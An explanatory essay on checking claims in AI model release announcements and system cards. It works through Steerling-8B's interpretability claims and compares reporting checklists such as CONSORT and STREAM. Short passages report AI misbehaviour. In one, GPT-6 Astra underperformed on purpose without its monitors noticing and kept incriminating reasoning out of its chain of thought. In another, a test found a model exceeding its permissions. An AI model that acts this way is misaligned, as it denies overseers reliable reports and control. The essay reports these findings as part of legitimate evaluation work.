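# Verifying interpretability and safety claims in AI model release announcements

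## What AI companies claim when they release a model

A model release is when an AI developer first lets other people use a new model, either through an online service or by handing over the model itself. The developer also publishes documents in which it makes claims about the model, for example that it writes better code than its rivals, refuses to help with weapons, or works in a way that people can inspect. Customers choose products based on these claims, and journalists and legislators repeat them. The claims mostly rest on first-party results, meaning that the developer ran the tests and chose which results to show. A third-party result comes from someone independent of the developer. Verifying a release claim means finding out, from outside the company, whether it is true.

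Most of these models are large language models, which read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in a text, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and it is more likely to write a token with a higher score. It calculates the scores using billions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model predicts the training text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, inspect the calculation as it happens and alter it. Nearly everyone outside OpenAI and Anthropic lacks the weights of those companies' leading models, and can only send text to the developer's servers and read the reply.

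### What the company publishes

A release announcement is the public post that presents a model, and the company writes it with customers in mind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, promises "a new standard for professional work" and covers office documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity first. Safety is the second-to-last heading, and pricing is the last. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published eight days earlier, has a similar structure. Anthropic reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and it gives a price per million tokens.

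Announcements also include benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way so that people can compare models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. When OpenAI announced an earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, it reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

A technical report is longer than the announcement and gives the methods and results behind it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the small company Guide Labs built its model Steerling-8B, and runs to more than a hundred pages, with definitions, formulas, training settings and appendices. All nine authors are on the Guide Labs team. A technical report can also exist in more than one version. The copy of this one on the company's own website lacks the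 chapter on post-training (the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour) that the other copy includes.

The largest laboratories now disclose much less about how they build their models than they used to. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture and training data from its technical report, citing competition and safety. Three years later, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed Claude Mythos 5's parameter count, architecture, training data or methods. By contrast, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B's weights and code for running it.

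### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). In a page or two, a developer would state what a model was and was not for, what data had gone into it, and how often it erred. They wanted the error rates split by group, since a good average can hide a bad result for, say, older women. Their worked examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores online comments for toxicity.

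OpenAI published a "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and later another for GPT-4. The word "system" matters because customers use a model together with the filters, monitoring and access rules that the company has put around it, and a filter may still block a request that gets past the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to general use. So "the model refuses" and "the product refuses" are separate claims, and one can be true without the other.

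The cards have also become much longer than the original idea called for. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of Anthropic's June 2026 card, notes that it ran to 319 pages. The November card for version 5.2 follows the same broad plan, judging by the section-by-section commentary in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic begins with a summary of training, then reports the tests on biological threats and autonomous AI research that its Responsible Scaling Policy (its own rules for severe risks) calls for. The next chapters cover cybersecurity, safeguards and the model's conduct when it acts on a user's behalf. A long chapter covers alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended. Anthropic looked there for cheating during training, escapes from test environments, dishonesty and skill at evading oversight. The card also assesses the model's welfare.

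OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) centres on the company's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI rates each model's biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI rated both new models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google instead published a short model card and put its tests for severe risks in a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework.

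Companies sometimes publish a model card after the model's release, or publish one that doesn't cover every version. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in late March 2025 and published its model card in mid-April. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

System cards are long, but they are where a company is most likely to publish unflattering results. OpenAI's announcement presented GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it did so without the monitors noticing.

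### Who checks

AI companies publish release announcements without outside approval. The largest laboratories do invite outside groups to test parts of a model before they publish its system card. Anthropic's system card for version 5.2, for example, has sections on work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and by the UK's AI Security Institute.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such an arrangement from the tester's side. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio tested versions with and without the outer filters, and found that an early version without them rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused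 every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have missed the early version's failure to refuse.

That is a good result for outside testing, but it required OpenAI to grant access and supply the unfiltered versions. After publication, checking depends on people reading closely and on the company correcting itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had a change log within two days, because some figures carried the wrong model's name and the text misstated the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, nineteen days after publishing the model's card, because it found that it had misconfigured the tests.

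### Four kinds of claim

An interpretability claim is a claim that people can see what inside the model produced a given output. The main claim in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* announcement (2026) is of this kind. The company says it can trace any group of tokens the model writes to words in the prompt, to topics that a human would recognise, and to training data.

Companies that call a model steerable claim that someone can change what it writes by altering its internal variables, without rewording the prompt or retraining the model. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), an essay that Guide Labs' chief executive revised after the release, reports that suppressing the topics responsible for harmful outputs inside Steerling-8B cut those outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than retraining on 10,000 labelled examples achieved.

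A developer claims benchmark parity when it says its model scores about as well as named rivals on standard tests. Guide Labs claims that Steerling-8B has a higher average score than LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two older models of similar size, and stays "within range" of models trained with several times more computing power.

A safety claim says that the model, or the product around it, will not do something harmful, or will do it less often. For example, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

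These kinds of claim overlap. Adebayo's claim of a fall from 80% to 29% is about both steerability and safety. The steerability part would be wrong if something other than the topics changed the output, and the safety part would be wrong if the judge is poor at deciding what counts as harmful.

### What makes a claim checkable

An outsider can check a claim if they know which result would disprove it and can obtain that result. Many claims meet only one of these conditions.

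A single case in which Astra overstepped on that test would contradict the 0% figure, so the claim meets the first condition. But to look for such a case, an outsider needs the test, access to the model in the same configuration and OpenAI's rule for what counts as overstepping. For other claims, the first condition is the problem. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk, and it published a good deal of evidence. For instance, graders estimated that reproducing the reports expert teams wrote with the model's help would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that nobody outside the company can tell how high the number would have had to be to trigger the threshold. Without knowing that, outsiders cannot count any result as evidence against the claim.

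Guide Labs' claim that Steerling-8B outscores LLaMA2-7B is much closer to being testable. The weights of both models are public, and so are standard benchmarks. Once everyone agrees on the tests and settings, a lower average score for Steerling-8B would show that the claim is false.

### How Steerling-8B works

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B on February 23, 2026. It has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, 1.2 trillion in the main run and another 150 billion with extra code and mathematics. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in blanked-out tokens. It writes in blocks, filling several blanks at once, while most language models write one token at a time from left to right.

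The model differs from an ordinary one just before the output. An ordinary model computes token scores directly from its last internal signal, a long list of unlabelled numbers. Guide Labs made its model split that signal into three parts. The first consists of about 33,700 labelled concepts (the announcement gives roughly 33,000), which are topics or styles that a person would recognise, such as Mediterranean cuisine or sarcasm. To get the labels, the company built a system called Atlas, which drew hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into the final list and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. The second part holds about 101,000 concepts that the model learned without labels. Adebayo mentions one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters. The third part, the residual, holds whatever fits neither of the others.

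The score of each possible next token is the sum of what the three parts contribute. With ℓ for the score of token *y*, φ for the contribution of one concept *c* and ρ for the residual, Madsen and colleagues' formula comes to this:

$$\ell_y = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{labelled}} \phi_c(y) \;+\; \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{unlabelled}} \phi_c(y) \;+\; \rho(y)$$

Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of". With invented numbers, two candidates might score as follows.

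| Next token | Labelled concepts | Unlabelled concepts | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| water | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 8.0 |

Suppose a model chooses "tea" over "water" because "tea" has more points, and 4.0 of its 6.0 points come from a concept labelled "hot drinks", which adds nothing to the score for "water". Setting that concept to zero leaves "tea" with 2.0 points, so "water" wins if it has more than 2.0. This is the simplest form of steering, and it uses the same sum that explains the output. The arithmetic is exact by design, but "hot drinks" may not be a fair name for what the variable holds. Madsen and colleagues keep the two questions separate by defining a concept as a pair, consisting of the variable that the model computes with and the description that a human reads.

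The other two traces work differently. To find which words in the prompt mattered, the company blanks out a word and measures how far the score of the output token falls. This is a fair test because the model saw blanks throughout its training. To trace an output to training data, the company searches for the texts that the model represents most similarly to the output. Madsen and colleagues state that this search shows similarity, not causation.

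In the announcement itself, Guide Labs made these claims:

- Steerling-8B is the first inherently interpretable language model, and people can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts and to the training data that "drove the output".
- On text held back from training, over 84% of the contribution to token scores comes from concepts, labelled and unlabelled together.
- Removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks.
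- The model detects labelled concepts in text with an AUC of 96.2%. (AUC is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher detection score than a passage without it; guessing gives 50%.)
- Users can suppress or amplify a concept while the model runs, without retraining.
- Averaged over seven benchmarks, the model beats LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B with less training compute, and is within range of models trained with 2 to 10 times more.
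- Steering by concept can replace thousands of safety-training examples.

The steering and safety claims came without figures. Guide Labs promised those for later posts, "in the coming weeks".

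## Breaking an announcement into claims that can be tested

To check an announcement, an outsider first has to rewrite it. One sentence often contains several claims, and each needs its own test. A testable claim has six parts:

- Model version: which weights, and which safeguards around them.
- Quantity measured: what the tester counts or scores, and in what unit.
- Comparator: the model or method on the other side of the comparison.
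- Test conditions: the data, prompts, settings and judge.
- Threshold: how large the result must be for the claim to hold.
- Refuting result: what a tester would have to observe to call the claim false.

The refuting result follows from the other five parts. If nobody can write it down, at least one of those is missing.

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B "outperforms both LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on overall average". As a testable claim, this means that the base version of Steerling-8B has a higher average score over seven benchmarks than either rival, by any margin, under settings that the company does not give. A lower average than either rival's would refute the claim.

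The version of a model matters because developers reuse names across versions. Madsen and colleagues report results for two saved versions of the Steerling-8B base model, one from the end of the main training run and one from after training on an additional 150 billion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the earlier version scores 29.8% and the later one 46.4%. There is also a version trained further to follow instructions.

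If part of a claim is missing, the checker should mark it "missing" rather than guess. If the checker picks plausible settings and finds that Steerling-8B loses on the benchmarks, the company can answer that it meant other settings, and the test will not have shown whether the claim was true.

### Steerling-8B's announcement, claim by claim

The table puts the main claims in the February announcement into this form. It has no column for the version because every claim is about the base model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The entries follow the announcement's wording, which omits some scores shown in its charts.

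| Claim | Quantity | Comparator | Conditions | Threshold | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inherently interpretable language model | Missing: no definition | All earlier language models | Not needed | Not needed | An earlier model that meets the definition |
| Traces output to the training data that "drove" it | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Same output after retraining without that data |
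| Beats LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B | Average of seven benchmarks | Named | Settings missing | Any margin | A lower average than either |
| "Within range" of models with 2–10 times more compute | Average of seven benchmarks | Not named | Settings missing | Missing | Cannot be stated |
| Over 84% of contribution comes from concepts | Share of contribution to token scores | Not needed | Held-out text, not identified | 84% | A lower share on the same text |
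| Removing the residual has a "small effect" | Change in benchmark scores | Same model with residual | "Several" tasks | Missing | Cannot be stated |
| Detects labelled concepts | AUC | Missing | Held-out text, not identified | 96.2% | A lower AUC on the same text |
| Users can suppress or amplify concepts | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Cannot be stated |
| Replaces thousands of safety-training examples | Missing | Safety training, method missing | Missing | "Thousands" | Cannot be stated |

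None of the nine rows is complete. The comparison with LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B comes closest, since it lacks only the settings. A tester would need the company's held-out text to reproduce the 84% and 96.2% figures. The rows with the most gaps come from the announcement's opening paragraph, which is the part most people read.

Later documents fill some of these gaps. In two cases they also change the claim.

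### Training data: cause or resemblance

Saying that certain training data "drove" an output is a causal claim. It means that the model would have written something else without those texts. The direct test is to remove the texts, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. The main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, so nobody will retrain the model for each sentence. Researchers can estimate the answer without retraining, but Madsen and colleagues judged the standard method intractable at this scale.

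They use the similarity search as a proxy instead, without claiming that it shows causation. The software splits an output into passages, turns each into a list of numbers and looks for the closest matches among 11 billion training passages.

Madsen and colleagues first define the search as using Steerling-8B's own representation of the text. They say the similarity scores are meaningful if they reflect that representation, which is guaranteed when the search and the prediction use the same encoder. But the stored numbers for the training passages come from a different, smaller model, which the company had used to label the text, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's internal signal into that model's terms. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and even the weaker claim, that the texts are similar in Steerling-8B's own representation, depends on how good the translation is. Madsen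 and colleagues report that the search finds the right passage 96.8% of the time, but they took those queries from the index itself, so the test skips the translation.

The company was slow to drop the causal wording. In the launch discussion on Hacker News, a technology forum, a reader asked what the demonstration meant by attributing 24% of a sentence to Wikipedia. The developer conceded that the company had not been "quite explicit" about the process and said the first release showed only concept similarities. Elsewhere in the discussion, the developer still wrote about which training data had caused an output.

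A month after the launch, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) again claimed to trace outputs to the documents that "shaped" them, but the scores it gave measure closeness in meaning. For the output "Barack Obama was the 44th US president", for example, the search returned passages about Abraham Lincoln. These passages are similar to the output, but they are unlikely to be why the model knows about Obama.

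So the evidence supports only the claim that the search returns training passages that resemble the output. Outsiders can't readily test even that, because Guide Labs' public software package, *Steerling*, does not directly support training-data attribution.

### Training compute: three ranges

Guide Labs puts its rivals' advantage at 2–7 times in the announcement's opening paragraph and 2–10 times further down. In June the figure became 2–16 times. A larger multiple makes Steerling-8B look more efficient for the same score.

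The 2–7 figure refers to training data, and the 2–10 figure refers to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The 2–16 figure also refers to compute, but for this one Madsen and colleagues list the comparison models: LLaMA2 7B, DeepSeek 7B and LLaDA 8B at about 2 times, OLMo 2 7B at 4, Gemma 1 7B at 5 and LLaMA3 8B at 16. Without LLaMA3 8B, the range would be 2–5.

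Can all three ranges describe the same rivals? Data and compute are closely linked. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, approximate training compute *C* as six times the number of parameters *N* times the number of training tokens *D*. The six cancels when one model is compared with another:

$$\frac{C_{\text{rival}}}{C_{\text{Steerling}}} \approx \frac{N_{\text{rival}}}{N_{\text{Steerling}}} \times \frac{D_{\text{rival}}}{D_{\text{Steerling}}}$$

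The June rivals all have roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, about as many as Steerling-8B, so the multiples for compute and data should nearly match. A rival with 16 times the compute should have had about 16 times the data, far outside a range of 2–7. Madsen and colleagues use a longer formula, but its extra terms add less than a fifth for a model of this size. Either LLaMA3 8B was not among the February rivals, or the company counted differently in June. The February announcement names only LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, which does not settle the question. A checker could look up the token count each rival's developer reports and redo the calculation.

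The list of rivals also shows that Madsen and colleagues are wrong to write that Steerling-8B is ahead of the models trained at comparable budgets. The three closest rivals in compute used about twice as much as Steerling-8B, and one of them, LLaDA 8B, has a clearly higher average score.

### The evidence for replacing safety training

Twenty-four days after the launch, Guide Labs published the evidence for its claim that concept control replaces thousands of safety-training examples, in the same post where it traced outputs to training documents. It took prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation from the WildGuard dataset and measured how often a model gave a harmful answer. The fall from 80% to 29% comes from this test.

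The weak point is that the comparison uses two different models. The company fine-tuned LLaMA-8B (that is, trained it further) on 10,000 corrective examples, but didn't do the same with Steerling-8B. The two models differ in design and training data, which could explain a gap that the company credits to the method. The post also omits LLaMA-8B's rate before fine-tuning, so readers can't work out how much the fine-tuning changed it.

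A better test would use two copies of Steerling-8B. The tester would apply concept control to one and fine-tune the other on more and more examples, until its rate of harmful answers also fell to 29%. If a few hundred examples were enough, the claim would be false.

It is also unclear what produced the 29%. Guide Labs used two techniques: suppressing the concepts behind a harmful answer, and copying into the model the internal pattern of a reply such as "I cannot help with that". According to the main text, the techniques reached 29% together, but according to the chart's caption, both approaches reached it. A model that received the refusal pattern on every prompt would refuse everything and score perfectly on a test made up of harmful requests, and the post has no results for harmless ones. The company admits that it has "only begun to stress-test" the method.

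The remaining, narrower claim is that concept control cut harmful answers by more than half on these prompts. The drop is substantial, but it does not show how many training examples the method replaces.

### A claim from OpenAI

Announcements from large laboratories have the same gaps. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" contains two claims, and the alignment claim is harder to define precisely.

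The phrase names a model but gives no quantity, conditions or threshold, and it compares that model with every other model in the world. OpenAI's system card compares Astra's alignment only with that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The rewritten claim can take its quantity from OpenAI's test of whether a model exceeds its permissions. Sol's 48% on that test was measured without its production safeguards, so the claim has to specify whether Astra was also tested without them.

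With those parts filled in, the claim is that Astra exceeds its permissions less often than Sol on OpenAI's test, under the same safeguards. An outsider with access could refute that. Supporting "the world's most aligned" would also require results for other companies' models on the same test. No model could score better than Astra's 0%, but even a tie would undermine "most".

The choice of what to measure also matters. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, but the slogan doesn't define "aligned", so it is unclear whether this difference counts against the claim.

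### Common faults

A single earlier example refutes a "first" claim, and the claim's wording determines what counts as one. Guide Labs calls Steerling-8B the first inherently interpretable language model in the title of its announcement, but later in the text it limits the claim to tracing outputs in three ways at a size of 8 billion parameters. Three months later, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presented a product built on Steerling-8B as the first inherently interpretable AI platform.

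Madsen and colleagues themselves cite earlier models that were interpretable by design, but say all of them were much smaller. These include Backpack language models from 2023, which attach interpretable meanings to each token. So the claim that specifies the model's size may well be true, but the title is true only under a definition that excludes Backpack models.

Claims that only one model can do something fail in the same way. Madsen and colleagues write that steering, which they define as controlling output without prompts, "is not possible in other existing models". But in the next paragraph they call adding a direction to a model's internal signal a well-established technique and cite four earlier papers on it. The real difference is that Steerling-8B learns its steering directions in training, while the older methods estimate them afterwards, and that claim is reasonable and testable.

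Words like "competitive" and "within range" have no threshold. A model two points behind its rivals is competitive, and a generous reader might say the same of one fifteen points behind. In June, Madsen and colleagues wrote that Steerling-8B is within about 10% of its rivals on average. This figure is an improvement, but it is still unclear whether it means 10% of the rivals' scores or 10 percentage points.

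Developers also offer demonstrations where readers need measurements. A demonstration shows that something happened at least once, in a case the developer picked. One reader on Hacker News noticed that every example in the Steerling-8B announcement was a good output, though tracing would be most useful for bad ones. The developer admitted this and later confirmed that the choice was deliberate. Another reader objected that an ordinary model, if told which datasets it had learned from, could be asked for attributions and would produce similar-looking ones. Examples alone can't rule that out without a comparison to such a model.

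The company's first post on steering, *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), contains both a demonstration and a measurement. For the demonstration, Nguyen steered a single prompt towards five different topics. For the measurement, Nguyen tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each and had another language model score the 2,000 results. Nguyen compared the steered text only with unsteered text, and not with the obvious alternative of asking for the topic in the prompt.

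Finally, some qualifications appear only in the technical report. In February the company wrote that Steerling-8B can explain every token it produces. In the June report, Madsen and colleagues wrote that they do not claim the entire model is human-understandable. They also disclosed problems in the main training run. Scores on two benchmarks fell from about the midpoint, and late in the run the labelled and unlabelled concepts began to carry overlapping information. The extra training restored the scores but reduced the measure of overlap by only 19%. Users of the finished model can ignore the temporary drop in scores, but the overlap still matters because it can give one group of concepts too much credit for an output and the other too little.

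### When "it's only a summary" is a good answer

A developer will probably reply that an announcement is a summary, which is reasonable up to a point, since a post with all six parts in every sentence would be unreadable. Guide Labs linked to a longer post on the model's design and promised in its software notes to publish a technical report within a few months. On Hacker News, it said that evidence supported all the claims and that future posts would clarify the one about training data.

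The reply is adequate if readers can find the missing parts on the day of the announcement, and if those parts make the claim more exact without changing its meaning. The names of the seven benchmarks meet both conditions, but the evidence on safety training fails the first because the company had not yet published it.

The word "drove" implies a causal link that Guide Labs disclaimed in its full account, published 108 days later. An accurate version would have been short enough for a summary. When the company presented the technical report in June, it wrote that the model traces an output to "the training data it resembles".

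## What a reporting checklist should require

Guide Labs ran its own benchmark comparisons, so it presumably knew the settings that its announcement left out. A reporting checklist is meant to prevent such omissions by listing the facts that people must state when they publish a result. Medical journals have used such lists for about thirty years, long enough for researchers to have tested whether they work. AI researchers have recently written several for model evaluations.

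### CONSORT

The best-known checklist is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first published in 1996. It covers randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to a treatment or a comparator by chance and see which group does better. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) set out the current version in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. It has 30 items and a diagram showing how many patients entered the trial, dropped out and were included in the analysis. The team asked 317 people which items to include, then discussed the answers with 30 experts.

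Several items in clinical trial checklists would suit a model release with little change. For each outcome, researchers must state what they measured (systolic blood pressure, for example), how they expressed it (such as the change since the start), how they combined the patients' results and when they measured it. These four details identify one calculation among the dozens that "blood pressure improved" could refer to. Researchers must also describe the treatment and the comparator in enough detail for someone else to repeat the trial, give each result with its precision, report harms, and disclose who funded the trial and what part the funder played.

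The 2025 version has a new open science section, where researchers give the trial's registration number and date and say where to find the trial plan, statistical plan, data and code. Elsewhere they list important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes they had not planned, with reasons. That item targets outcome switching, which the COMPare project has tracked in medical journals.

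The CONSORT group cannot enforce its guidelines, but journals can, by refusing papers that ignore them. *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* reports that more than 600 journals endorse CONSORT. Endorsement may amount to only a sentence of support in the instructions to authors, but dozens of journals require authors to submit a completed checklist, according to *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*.

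CONSORT covers what a trial report should include, and Hopewell and colleagues state that nobody should use it to grade the quality of the trial. A trial is weaker if the doctors who judged the patients' progress knew who had received the drug, but a paper that admits this still meets the item on blinding. This division is practical because experts disagree about what makes a good trial, and the answer varies with the disease, but they can usually agree on whether a paper reports a fact. Readers can then use the reported facts to judge the quality for themselves. Similarly, an AI company that discloses that its benchmark had ten questions and that it ran the test once has reported well, even though its result is very weak evidence.

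An extension called CONSORT-AI has covered trials of medical AI tools since 2020. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* adds 14 items, including the skills users need, the setting in which staff use the tool, and how its inputs and outputs are handled. A later review, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials against it and found that the median trial met 90% of the items. The checklist probably had little to do with this, since only 10 of the trials mentioned using it and only 3 of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. The items most often missing were the version of the algorithm, access to the tool or its code, and a reference to the trial's plan. An outsider needs much the same information to repeat a test of a language model.

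### STREAM, a checklist for dangerous capabilities

CONSORT-AI applies to trials with patients, so it doesn't cover benchmark scores in a release announcement. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the nearest equivalent for AI companies, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which lists 28 items for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They revised the list after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting an item's minimum standard and one point for meeting its fuller standard.

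Under STREAM, a company gets credit only for facts stated in the model report itself, so human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper don't count. A company may keep dangerous details private, but to get credit for them it must give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body must vouch for them in the report.

The items fall into six categories.

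Under **threat relevance**, the company reports three things: whom it is worried about and which ability the test measures; a sample question and answer, with parts redacted if necessary; and which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, the worry is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. In another, a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, is strong evidence that the model cannot solve laboratory problems like an expert. A score above 60% is only a reason for more tests, because the questions are easier than real laboratory work.

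**Test construction, grading and scoring** has nine items. Three apply to every test and cover the number of questions, the answer format and scoring, and who wrote and checked the answer key. Three more apply if people grade the answers, and cover the graders' qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. The last three apply if an AI model grades the answers, and cover which model it was, its instructions, and whether anyone compared its marks with a human's or another model's. These details matter because AI graders sometimes favour answers from models of their own family.

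The three **elicitation** items are which version the company tested and how it differs from the released one, which safeguards were on, and what prompts, tools and computing limits the testers used. Without these facts, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the knowledge, that it refused to answer, or that the testers didn't try very hard.

A checklist should require companies to report three things about model performance. The first is the main statistics, usually the mean and the highest score, the highest because a single dangerous answer can be enough to do harm. The second is a measure of uncertainty, with the number of runs, and the third is the results under other test conditions. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a model averages 47.3% in the standard set-up and 63.7% with extra software, higher computing limits and the best of five attempts, so a reader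 who saw only the first figure would underestimate the model.

**Baseline performance** has five items, three for tests with a human comparison and two for tests without one. If there is a human comparison, the company reports how many people took the test, how it recruited them, how they scored, how long they had and what they could look up. If there isn't, the company explains why and offers another point of comparison.

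**Results interpretation** has five items. The company states its conclusion and the evidence it relied on, and what results would have changed that conclusion. It also predicts how much the model's performance may improve over the next few months, states how long staff had to consider the results before release, and describes any serious disagreement among staff. The item on time is included because staff at some companies have had only hours or days to consider the results.

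A test never has to meet all 28 items, because some are alternatives. If a company uses one kind of grader and a human baseline, 23 apply. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable item. Like CONSORT, STREAM covers only reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

Little of this is peculiar to weapons, and the items on scoring and elicitation would suit almost any benchmark claim.

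### What three leading companies left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM reporting standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who wrote the paper, had all helped write the standard. They picked these reports for being among the most detailed of spring 2025, so the average company would probably have done worse. The reports also came out before STREAM did, so the scores reflect the companies' existing habits rather than their willingness to follow the standard.

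For most tests, two of the three researchers separately scored every applicable item and wrote down their reasons. Only one did the first round for Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for objections. They concede that some judgement was unavoidable even with detailed scoring rules.

On a generous measure that gives each item the best score any test in any of the reports achieved, the companies together at least partly met 16 of 23 items and fully met 8. Individual tests did much worse. OpenAI's test of laboratory protocols at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items, and its set of long biology questions met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

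The companies often left out different things. All three used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included. Each could have improved its report by adding what a rival had reported.

Including human scores can change the impression a report gives. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. The answer format also mattered, since o3's virology result looked different once outside testers used the harder version.

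None of the reports met the remaining seven items, even partly. Reed and colleagues single out three of these:

- Sample questions. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether they called for recalling facts or for planning. Companies may fear giving away dangerous information or letting test questions leak into training data, but a single redacted question carries little risk of either.
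- Full details of elicitation. Some of these may help attackers or be commercially valuable. An independent body could check them privately and confirm that the testing was thorough.
- The results that would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for single tests but did not explain how the tests would combine into a higher risk level.

The third gap was still there eighteen months later. It is what Mowshowitz objected to in Anthropic's biological risk decision on Mythos 5.2.

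Nobody appears to have published a second version of STREAM or scored the 2026 system cards against the first version. Those cards are far longer, but they could still lack a sample question.

### Evaluation Cards

Scoring reports by hand is slow, and three reports are a small sample. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead built software that collects published results from leaderboards, testing tools and volunteers' contributions, puts them in a common format and shows which details are missing. The companies do not have to fill in anything. In June 2026 the collection covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 by another count in the same paper).

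Ghosh and colleagues checked whether an outsider could rerun the results for 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule. The test was lenient. For an ordinary benchmark, it required only two settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum answer length. Benchmarks for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, required a few more.

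| Missing detail | How often |
|---|---|
| At least one setting needed for a rerun | 96.5% of combinations |
| Maximum answer length | 95.6% of combinations |
| Temperature | 93.9% of combinations |
| Evaluation plan and limits (agent benchmarks only) | 100% of combinations |
| A result from a second party | 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs |

The collection held results from both the developer and a third party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the third parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers supplied 0.0%.

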